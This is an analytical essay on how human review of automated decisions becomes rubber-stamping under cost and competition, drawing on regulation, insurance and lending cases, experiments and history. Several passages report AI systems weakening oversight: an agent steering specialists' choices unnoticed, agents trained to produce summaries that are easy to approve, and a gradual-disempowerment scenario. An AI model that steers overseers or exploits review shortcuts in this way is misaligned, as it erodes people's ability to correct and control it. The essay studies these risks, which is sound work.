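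Fear of a shared disaster is the most convincing of the three explanations. A mistaken nuclear launch could bring retaliation that destroys the country responsible, so each government has a reason to keep people in charge even if its rival does not. That reason is weaker for drones, because a mistaken strike mostly harms people on the other side. But Russia has as much to lose from nuclear war as anyone, and it joined neither the Western promise of 2022 nor the statement by Biden and Xi. Its poor relations with the West may explain this better than any wish to automate a launch.

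The promise may also have been easy to make because it described what these governments were already doing. None of them is known to have wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, so none had to give up a weapon or a plan. If so, the nuclear rule has hardly faced the competition that weakens other protections. Its survival is then poor evidence that states would keep a similar promise about drones, since breaking that one could win them battles.

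## When does a human signature count as a human decision?

If a rule requires a person to approve every strike, an army can comply by having an officer spend 20 seconds approving each one. Banks and insurers can review loans and claims in much the same way. Regulators have therefore tried to define what a person must do before an approval counts as a decision. Their tests focus on the reviewer's knowledge and authority, but evidence from workplaces and experiments suggests that how much time reviewers have, how heavy their workload is and the order in which they do the work matter at least as much.

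### What regulators ask of a reviewer

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will impose new duties on businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan, housing or health care. The duties apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business can therefore avoid them by keeping a person involved. Taft's *Reminder* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out three conditions that this person must meet:

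- They know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision.
- They review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulations don't reserve any decision for people. A lender whose loan officers fail the test may still let software refuse applicants, as long as it tells them beforehand, explains the system on request and lets them opt out. It generally doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a human. The test mainly determines how much paperwork a business must do, which gives the business a reason to meet its three conditions as cheaply as possible.

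Similarly, guidelines that the EU's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far a person takes part, and at what stage. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, puts more weight on evidence. Under its guidance on AI, if reviewers routinely agree with the software and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated. British law has used the phrase "meaningful human involvement" since 2025.

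In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice instead looked at how strongly the bank relied on the credit score, and did not ask whether the bank's employee was competent. The EDPS similarly suggests, as practical advice rather than a reading of the law, that organisations presume a system is making the decisions when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Under this approach, a well-trained loan officer with full authority could still fail the test by following the score almost every time. But as with the Durham police and HART, frequent agreement is a reason to investigate, not proof of rubber-stamping.

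### Time, workload and the cost of disagreeing

None of California's three conditions covers how long a reviewer has for each case. Someone who reviews 30 cases in a seven-hour day has 14 minutes for each, while someone who reviews 420 has one minute. Both may have the same training and power to change the result. A regulator could argue that the second reviewer cannot be analysing anything, but would need the employer's records to prove it.

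The conditions also don't cover what happens to a reviewer who disagrees with the machine. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that a reviewer needs incentives and real engagement, as well as time and information, to contest a machine's output. According to the EDPS, some operators who can override a system don't, because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right.

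A simple calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that a reviewer gains one unit of credit for correctly overriding the machine, loses *c* units for overriding it wrongly, and neither gains nor loses by approving its proposal. If *p* is the probability that the machine is wrong, as the reviewer sees it, overriding is worthwhile for the reviewer only when:

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If the penalty for a wrong override equals the credit for a correct one, a self-interested reviewer should override whenever the machine is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty is nine times the credit, the reviewer should override only when more than 90% sure the machine is wrong, and so would approve a decision they were 85% sure was an error. The reviewer has the same formal authority in both cases. An employer can lower the threshold by protecting people who override in good faith, as the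 EU's platform directive requires for staff who oversee automated systems.

### The foreclosure affidavits

Before 2010, American mortgage companies turned a legal safeguard into rubber-stamping without any AI. In about half the states, a lender generally has to go to court to take a borrower's home. To win without a trial, lenders usually filed an affidavit in which an employee swore, from personal knowledge, that the borrower had defaulted and owed a stated sum. When foreclosures surged after the housing crash, companies had small teams sign these affidavits in bulk, which became known as robo-signing.

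Jeffrey Stephan, who led one of these teams at GMAC Mortgage, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. Even if he signed for eight hours every working day, he would have had about a minute for each. He signed affidavits claiming personal knowledge he did not have, and he signed them without a notary present.

In September 2010, GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon paused foreclosures. In February 2012, five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other abuses.

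Most of the affidavits were probably right about the default. Federal banking regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files in late 2010 and found that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments. But they found a small number of foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was in bankruptcy or had begun a trial loan modification. Signing an affidavit without reading it does no visible harm when the file is correct, but it fails in the exceptional cases that the check is meant to catch.

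### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used a system called PxDx to compare the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and procedures the company accepted for that diagnosis. If they did not match, a company doctor signed a denial. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said reviewers could submit 50 denials in ten seconds without opening a patient's file.

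Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx did not use AI and helped it pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive tests. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the reviews took place after treatment. This timing reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, because a patient could still be left with the bill. Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5% of them to do so.

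Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, arguing that their plans entitled them to a medical director's own judgment of whether their treatment was necessary. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a case if true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

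If ProPublica's figures are right, this practice would fail a test like California's. The doctors knew what a mismatch meant and had the authority to pay the claim, but nobody can analyse a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds. California's second condition therefore covers time indirectly in extreme cases, but it would be much harder to apply to a doctor who spent four minutes on a claim that needed twenty. The public learned of the 1.2 seconds only because journalists obtained Cigna's records.

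Pressure on doctors is even harder to see from outside. In 2024, ProPublica reported that Debby Day, a doctor who had reviewed cases for Cigna, said managers tracked her speed and threatened to fire her for working too slowly. Cigna disputed her account. If she was right, Cigna's reviewers had the authority to examine a case carefully but risked their jobs by taking the time to do it.

### Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

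People follow machines even in experiments where nobody threatens to fire them, so bad management can't explain all rubber-stamping. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that relied on people to supervise public-sector algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use the software. His review covers an earlier generation of tools, many of which gave an official a single score.

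Green and Yiling Chen had tested one such tool in 2019 by asking participants to assess criminal defendants before trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that participants anchored on the score, and that in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions. The participants were not judges, so the experiment is better evidence of how people in general use scores than of how courts do.

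Professionals make similar mistakes, even experienced ones. In a 2023 experiment that EDPS cites, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced were misled more often, and their accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

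Skill may sometimes make matters worse. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but a hospital can't assume that the software won't cause its best readers to miss cancers.

Paying people to be careful may not help much either. Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, who answered hard questions and could always say they didn't know. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that deliberately wrong AI suggestions cut accuracy to about a third of what people achieved without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. The participants had no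 particular expertise in the questions, unlike a doctor reviewing a claim.

People do not always defer to machines, however. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite research in which people underused machines or rejected them after seeing a mistake. A reviewer who distrusts a good system will add errors by overriding it. Excessive deference and excessive distrust both come from failing to tell when the machine is right, so telling reviewers to be more sceptical would reduce the first but increase the second.

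### Following the agent 86% of the time

In those experiments the machine was sometimes plainly wrong. But many reserved decisions have no single right answer, so a reviewer who follows the machine may make no error that anyone could detect. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), an Anthropic study, tested how people decide in such cases. Fifty specialists in causal analysis used a version of the company's coding agent to evaluate an advisory programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. They faced four choices of method, each with two defensible options. Without their knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

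Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that specialists chose the option an AI agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Some specialists had chosen before they heard the agent's arguments. They changed 60% of those choices when the agent favoured the other option, and 6% when it agreed.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it argued for expanding the programme, 54% of the specialists recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it argued for something else. In the main analysis, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But in an exploratory analysis, the options the agent had favoured on the earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.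 The specialists seem to have made the last decision fairly independently, but based on an analysis the agent had largely shaped. A rule that reserves only the last decision for people would not protect the earlier choices.

Afterwards, 77% of the specialists repeated the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half of those who answered a questionnaire considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. They may have been sincere, since people are poor at noticing what has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents relied on manipulated asking prices as heavily as students did, but mostly denied it. Reviewers who are required by law to record their reasons will therefore give plausible ones whether or not they formed their own judgment.

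The trial doesn't show that following the agent was a mistake, because both options were defensible and the agent may have argued well. The agent's users also finished faster and made fewer serious errors than 11 participants who chose to work without it, though those 11 had less experience on average. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That delay is unlikely to explain such a large effect. The consequences would be greatest if thousands of officials used the same agent, because its preferences could then decide the same kind of question everywhere, even though different officials signed the decisions.

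*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites the trial to argue that a human's formal authorization may not guarantee a human decision. It suggests checking reviewers by planting errors in the proposals they receive. This would show whether reviewers catch mistakes, but it would not reveal the influence measured in the trial, because none of the agent's options was wrong.

### Losing the skill to disagree

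A person who often works with a machine may also become less able to do the work without it. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The study compared colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

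Before the doctors began using the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they began using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The 6-percentage-point difference had a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points. Doctors who had grown used to the software's prompts probably searched less carefully when it was off.

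The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including the 734 with the software. That was nearly three-quarters more than before, and busier doctors may have missed more. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. And three months is a short time to lose a skill built over years, so the doctors may instead have lost a habit of attention that they could quickly recover.

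Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this problem will be worse with AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own. They summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer", and build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983. The operator of a more capable machine gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so they are badly prepared when the machine fails and leaves them the hardest cases.

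The paper also describes how the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate their agents. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because its summary is short and confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success. Training on many such approvals could produce agents whose summaries are even easier to approve without thinking. This is plausible, but the paper states a position and reports no experiment that tests the whole loop.

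Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine offers results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first reply is persuasive. The second may be right, but much of their evidence for a lasting decline comes from self-reports and short studies, which can't show how someone will perform after five years of practice with agents.

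Another objection is that people will no longer need to supervise AI once developers can make it reliably do what its users want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has shown this is achievable and that current laws require oversight anyway. The objection also matters less than it seems for reserved decisions. If a decision is reserved so that someone can answer for it, that person needs to understand it even when the machine is right. A judge who has forgotten how to weigh evidence cannot explain or defend the verdict she signs, even if it is sound.

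Their proposed remedies include regular work without AI, breaks and rotation between tasks, and choosing reviewers who do not benefit when an output is approved. They would also remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. Most of these remedies take staff time, and the paper does not estimate how much.

### Reviewers who improved the result

People sometimes correct machines. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about suspected child abuse see a computer-generated risk score before deciding whether to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the system when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

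Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied the same office in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Following the system alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, compared with 9% in the staff's decisions. The difference shows that the staff were doing more than approving the score, though it doesn't prove that each decision was better.

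Unlike Cigna's doctors, the staff in Allegheny used their own information about the case. They heard what the caller alleged, while the score came from government records, so they could notice when a low score did not fit a frightening call. As with military targets, more time helps reviewers only if they have other information to check.

Extra information is useful only to someone who can judge its value. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines American judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. All of the judges had the legal authority to disagree, so a test based on authority would not have distinguished the best judges from the worst.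 A court that wanted to benefit from human judgment would have to evaluate each judge's overrides, which judges might well resist as a threat to their independence.

Whether a person judges a case before or after seeing the software's assessment also makes a difference. In German breast-cancer screening, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) compared radiologists' results with and without AI support for about 460,000 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the support and 5.7 without it, and using it did not lead them to call more women back for further tests. One function gave no alert until the radiologist had judged a scan normal, then prompted a second look if the software had rated the scan highly suspicious. About 200 cancers were diagnosed as a result of these second looks. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison was not randomised, though the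 researchers adjusted for known differences.

This function uses the machine to challenge a judgment a person has already made, whereas Cigna's doctors were asked to confirm one the software had made for them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same order for agents, with reviewers recording their own view before they see the recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that such design features reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions, but participants liked them less than simpler designs. Employers may like them less too, because a reviewer who decides first has to do the whole job, so the software saves that person no time.

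## Why does competition weaken such protections?

Careful human review takes paid staff time, which is an expense for any organisation, including a government agency with a fixed budget and no rivals. Competition adds the risk that a company still paying for careful review will lose business to one that has stopped.

### What ten minutes of review costs

A hypothetical lender decides 100,000 applications a year and pays reviewers $60 an hour to spend ten minutes on each. Review costs the lender $10 a decision, or $1 million a year.

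If human review costs $10 an application and the rest of the processing costs $5, review makes up two-thirds of the total. If new software then cuts the rest to 5 cents, review makes up more than 99% of the total, although the reviewers are no slower and no better paid. Review becomes the obvious thing to cut only because the other steps got cheaper.

The lender could save 99.8% of this money and still obey a rule that requires only a person's approval. If its reviewers spent 1.2 seconds on each decision, the average that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, review would cost 2 cents a decision, or $2,000 a year. A company in this position has little reason to lobby for repeal, which is one reason to expect such protections to be lost in practice more often than they are formally loosened.

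### Two firms that would both rather keep the reviewer

Now suppose two lenders compete for the same customers. If both keep careful review, each earns $2 million a year. If both drop it, they cut their prices to match each other and each earns $1 million. If only one drops it, that firm takes most of the business and earns $3 million, while the other earns nothing. The table shows what one firm earns, in millions of dollars a year.

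| | The other firm keeps review | The other firm drops review |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps review | 2 | 0 |
| This firm drops review | 3 | 1 |

A firm earns 1 more by dropping review, whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms therefore drop review and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 2 each by keeping it.

An expected penalty above 1 for dropping review makes keeping it the better choice, whatever the rival does. If the expected penalty is 1.5 and the rival keeps review, a firm earns 2 by keeping it and 1.5 by dropping it. If the rival drops review, the firm breaks even by keeping it and loses 0.5 by dropping it. But the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so a regulator that catches one offender in ten would have to set the fine above 10, more than three times the most a firm can earn in this example.

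Firms that compete year after year might keep human review without a regulator. Suppose each firm keeps it until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A firm that cheats makes 1 more in profit this year and 1 less in every later year, so it has no reason to cheat if it values each year's profit at least half as much as the previous year's. But this only works if each firm notices when the other cheats. A firm would probably hear that a competitor had dismissed its reviewers, but not that the reviewers now spent one minute on a file instead of ten.

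*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how the companies that build the most advanced AI, like countries, can each slow their own work but not their rivals', so all of them move faster than any of them thinks wise. The paper accepts the company leaders' claim that none of them can slow down alone. That may be too generous, because the claim also excuses whoever makes it.

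### Why the last human step is the hardest to keep

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in the 1960s that speeding up part of a job helps less and less as the remaining part comes to dominate the total time. If *p* is the share of the work that a company automates and *s* is how many times faster the automated steps become, then:

speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Take a job that used to need 100 hours of human work, and suppose that automated steps run 100 times faster.

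| Share of the work automated | Speed-up | Jobs finished one after another in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | about 2 | 20 |
| 90% | about 9 | 92 |
| 99% | about 50 | 503 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

If a job takes 100 hours by hand and machines do each step 100 times faster, keeping the last hour of human work halves the company's output compared with full automation. When half the job was still manual, automating one more hour would have raised output by just 2%. The loss from keeping the last hour grows as machines get faster. If they worked 1,000 times faster than people, full automation would produce 11 times as much as 99% automation.

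*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* uses Amdahl's law to argue that as AI developers automate more of their work, each decision they keep in human hands puts them at a greater disadvantage, especially if an early lead over competitors could become permanent.

The law applies to steps that have to wait for one another. A lender can have 50 people review applications at the same time, so review delays each applicant but doesn't limit how many the lender can handle, and the lender faces only the $10 cost. In research, one experiment often depends on the result of the last, and an army under fire may not be able to wait at all. The pressure to remove people should therefore be much greater in AI development and combat than in lending.

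### How better software makes deference look reasonable

Suppose a machine gets 5% of cases wrong, and reviewers who check every case catch 60% of its errors. They correct three cases in every 100, so at $10 a review, each correction costs $333. A later version gets only 1% wrong, but its errors are subtler and the reviewers are out of practice, so they catch only 10% of the errors. Each correction now costs $10,000, and a manager could sensibly ask whether the reviewers are worth keeping.

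*The Non-Delegable Core* (Engin and Hand, 2025) describes an "Accountability-Capability Paradox", in which the more an AI system surpasses people, the less able they are to oversee it meaningfully. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) adds that each improvement in AI raises the standard an overseer has to meet and removes some of the practice needed to meet it. It illustrates the pace of improvement with GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions on which human experts score about 65%. The best AI score rose from 39% in late 2023 to about 94% by 2026.

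Decisions can improve even as oversight weakens. In the invented example, the share of cases that end up wrong falls from 2% to 0.9%, although the reviewers have become almost useless. The paradox is mainly a problem for people who want someone to answer for each decision, or who fear that all copies of the system share a hidden fault.

Authority can also shift to an automated system while the formal arrangements stay the same. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) gives the example of a diagnostic tool that clinicians trust so much that they rarely override it. The tool is officially advisory but has in effect begun to make the decisions. The paper suggests that hospitals track how often clinicians override such tools, although a falling rate may just mean that the tool has improved.

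Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, explains the shift using economists' distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and proposes the options. A manager who approves one of three plans drafted by software keeps only formal authority. Park's experiments suggest that some of the real authority passes to the software's supplier. In one experiment, an open model trained to follow its developer's values was much less able than the untrained version to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it. The scenarios were artificial, but companies that buy the same model may well acquire the same leanings.

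*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that customers pay for AI agents partly because they work without review. An agent that stopped for approval at every step would save little labour. The paper also finds that public documentation usually covers an agent's tools and activity logs in detail but seldom shows where people can step in or who can reverse an action. Developers may have unpublished safeguards, but a buyer comparing products would have trouble choosing the one that is easier to control.

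### Drift that nobody chooses

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen modelled how safety weakens without anyone deciding to weaken it. He pictured an organisation's work as moving within three limits. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, staff have an unacceptable workload beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that managers press for more output at lower cost, while workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures push the work towards the safety limit.

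If a company cut its reviewers' time by 20% a year, a ten-minute review would shrink to about 64 seconds in a decade. No single cut would seem dangerous, because most files are correct and nobody sees the errors that a longer look would have caught. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced this sort of drift in a computer simulation, which shows that these pressures are enough to cause it in principle, but not how common it is. Some organisations that do dangerous work have learned to operate close to the safety limit without crossing it.

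The number of decisions can also outgrow the staff available to review them. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* suggests that institutions ask who would review the extra decisions if their use of an AI system rose a hundredfold. Without more staff, a reviewer who now spends ten minutes on each decision would have six seconds. Employees adopt faster models as soon as they arrive, so accountability falls behind unless someone works to expand it.

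Laws can lose their effect in a similar way. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, found that most American social programmes had survived attempts to cut them since the 1970s, but protected people less and less completely as people's risks changed. Political scientists call this policy drift. According to Farrell (2005), in *Layering and Drift*, abolishing an American programme is extremely difficult because so many institutions can block a change. The same obstacles help anyone who wants an old programme to go out of date, because they only need to block the update.

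A rule against "solely" automated decisions is vulnerable to drift because it covers less of what matters as software takes over the analysis and leaves a person only the final approval. Legislators sometimes catch up, as California's did when SB 1120 extended the rule on denying medical care to cover software. Galvin and Hacker studied drift in American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance, and argue that it creates new interests and alliances that respond to the disruption. These groups can oppose the drift, but the damage already done limits what they can achieve.

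### Who lobbies for the rule?

Suppose that repealing a requirement for human review would save five insurers $2 million each per year, but would also cause 2,000 of their two million customers to wrongly lose $10,000 each year. The insurers would save $10 million in total, and their customers would lose $20 million. Each insurer would still have a good reason to hire a lobbyist to push for repeal. Each customer would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000, an expected loss of about $10 a year, and would be unlikely to spend a day at the legislature to prevent it.

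The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot to gain organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Engin and colleagues see a similar imbalance in digital government. They argue that companies pursuing commercial goals largely set its direction because nobody else has the mandate, capacity and opportunity to assert the public interest.

The same argument implies some exceptions. Doctors, nurses and therapists are organised and lobby to keep work reserved for them, while loan applicants have no comparable association. If Olson was right, licensing rules should therefore outlast data-protection rules of similar strictness. The 2,000 customers also become easier to organise once they have lost their money and can find one another, as the victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme did. Protection may therefore return after a scandal, but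 too late to help the victims who pressed for it.

### Do governments undercut one another?

Governments competing for investment can face the same choice as the two lenders. If one relaxes a reservation and attracts companies, its neighbours may relax theirs to keep up, and then none of them has an advantage.

This pressure is stronger when a company can escape a rule by moving. A delivery company cannot avoid the EU's platform directive by moving its headquarters out of France while its couriers still work there. But parties to an international arbitration can often choose the country whose law governs the proceedings, and an AI developer can put a new research centre almost anywhere with enough electricity and skilled staff. Competition is therefore likely to weaken protections in arbitration and AI research before it weakens those in delivery work.

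Competition won't necessarily lead governments to adopt the same rules. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects the United States, China and the EU to keep governing AI differently because their institutions developed differently. The EU has a long tradition of protecting workers, for example, and China's Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy. These differences make a uniform race to the bottom less likely, although a government can loosen particular rules without abandoning its approach.

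### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument about competition from companies to whole societies. It has six steps:

- Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
- People influence them deliberately, for instance by voting, and also indirectly, because these systems depend on human work.
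- If AI does the work, people lose both kinds of influence.
- AI also pursues harmful goals more effectively wherever a system already rewards them.
- Trouble spreads from one system to another, as when companies turn profits into political power.
- Eventually people can no longer affect what happens to them and may be unable to meet basic needs.

According to the paper, companies that insist on strict human oversight lose ground to companies that hand control to AI, and anyone who resists the pressure is eventually replaced by someone who doesn't. This argument doesn't depend on any AI system plotting to take power. On this view, a law reserving decisions for people would offer only temporary protection, because legislators would have less reason to listen to citizens whose work and taxes they no longer needed.

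Jedlička objects that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that limits it. In particular, it leaves little room for people to organise and fight back. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters used collective bargaining and a strike to demand rules on AI. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion.

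Jedlička is right that people would probably resist, but they might not succeed. As Jedlička concedes, machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. Neither paper estimates how strong resistance would have to be to succeed. *Gradual Disempowerment* is most convincing about the direction of the pressure if AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly everything. It is a poor guide to whether a particular decision will stay reserved for humans, because that depends on penalties, customers and organised interests, which differ between industries.

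### What pushes the other way?

In the two-firm example, a company keeps review if doing so is worth more than 1 to it, and several smaller reasons can add up to that. If dropping review would cost it 0.4 in expected fines, 0.3 in damages, 0.2 in higher insurance premiums and 0.2 in lost customers, the total is 1.1, so keeping review becomes its best choice.

Some customers will pay for a human decision. If a fifth of a lender's applicants would pay $15 extra for a careful human review that costs the lender $10, the lender can profitably offer one. But only the applicants who paid would get it, and software would decide for everyone else. Often the person affected isn't the customer. An employer may choose a worker's health insurer, and diners choose a delivery app without knowing how it dismisses couriers.

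Liability works better when the harm is large and easy to prove. In the earlier example, review cost $10,000 for each error caught. A company concerned only with money would keep the reviewers if an uncaught error cost it more than that on average. If one injured person in 20 sued and won, each successful claim would have to be worth more than $200,000. Liability can also encourage automation, because a hospital may face lawsuits for not using software once it is clearly more accurate than doctors.

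Insurers see claims from many companies, so they may notice a pattern of errors before any one company does. They can then charge more to cover unreviewed decisions or refuse to cover them. But insurers want to limit what they pay out, so they will support human review only while it reduces losses. If unreviewed decisions lead to fewer claims, insurers have good reason to charge less to cover them.

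Companies can also win business by being able to defend their decisions. A bank that has to explain a refusal will prefer a credit-scoring supplier that can explain the score. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that recording the evidence and objections before a decision also protects people who made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. Hospitals and banks that expect lawsuits value this protection. But software can produce much of that record, so the advantage goes to any company that documents its decisions well, whether people or software make them.

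These advantages give reason to hope for a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a stricter practice, benefits, and leads others to copy it. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined 50 older methods of control, including referees in football and the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line. Almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. These cases show that going first can work, but not how often it does, because a collection of well-known methods probably omits many that people tried and abandoned.

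In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, committed his company to the same step. Rivals had less to lose by copying this promise than by requiring a person to approve each important decision, because giving evaluators access slows a company down much less.

### When should a reservation survive?

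A company has little reason to abandon human review when it costs almost nothing, as with a decision that comes up once in decades. This fits the wide agreement on reserving nuclear launches. Where review is expensive, the pressures described above should leave it intact only under several conditions:

- Dropping it costs the company more in fines, damages, insurance and lost customers than it saves in wages and time.
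- The rule covers every competitor for the same business, including those based abroad.
- Regulators, courts or customers can distinguish a real decision from a signature.
- An organised group benefits enough from the rule to defend it when others ask legislators to loosen it.

A fine that once deterred a company from removing its last human reviewers may stop deterring it, even if the law doesn't change. As software gets faster, the company saves more money by removing them. Legislators can partly prevent this by tying the maximum fine to turnover, as the GDPR does, so that the possible fine rises as the company grows.

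## What happened to earlier rules that required a person?

Long before modern AI, costs and competition were weakening rules that required a person. American states made railways run trains with full crews and barred corporations from practising medicine. The US aviation regulator had to approve aircraft designs, and Australian welfare officers checked people's pay records before claiming back benefits. These four cases were chosen because the protections weakened, so they can show how that happens but not how often. They also over-represent disasters, because governments hold inquiries when something goes badly wrong and rarely when a rule falls out of use without hurting anyone.

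These rules required a second person keeping watch on a train, a doctor who didn't take orders from investors, an engineer who answered to the government, or a caseworker who had seen the payslips. None of them was written to keep out AI. In the welfare case, the pressure came from a budget rather than a market.

### Train crews in the United States

An Arkansas law of 1907 required freight trains of more than 25 cars, on railways with over 50 miles of line, to carry at least six people: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. Many other states passed similar "full crew" laws as safety measures. These laws closely resemble rules that reserve decisions for humans, but they only required people to be on the train.

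By the 1960s most freight engines ran on diesel, and firemen no longer had a furnace to tend. Railways called their jobs "featherbedding", meaning pay for unnecessary work, and complained that the cost made it harder to compete with other transport. The unions answered that firemen kept a lookout, helped with repairs and could relieve an engineer in an emergency. They also said that trains had become longer and faster and that more cars were using the crossings.

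The U.S. Supreme Court considered both arguments in 1968 and refused to strike down the Arkansas laws. An arbitration board had found that firemen did useful work but that railways could do without them in most freight and yard jobs. The railways put the cost of the laws in Arkansas at $7.6 million a year, which was the wages of the disputed workers. They admitted that the true cost was lower, because without those workers they would have to pay the remaining crew more. The court held that legislators and voters should decide how much to pay for extra safety.

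Voters mostly sided with the railways. Arkansas voted to keep its full-crew laws in 1958, with 55.5% against repeal, according to Ballotpedia's *Arkansas Repeal of Full Crew Laws, Initiative 1 (1958)*. But voters in California, North Dakota and Arizona approved measures to cut crews in 1964, and Washington State followed in 1966. Tolan (1966), in *Initiative Measure 233*, told Washington's voters that the state's full-crew law cost more than $4 million a year and that no other western state still had one. This is the pressure we would expect when governments compete, because each repeal gave the next campaign an argument. Opponents of repeal replied in the same pamphlet that freight rates had risen in three western states after repeal.

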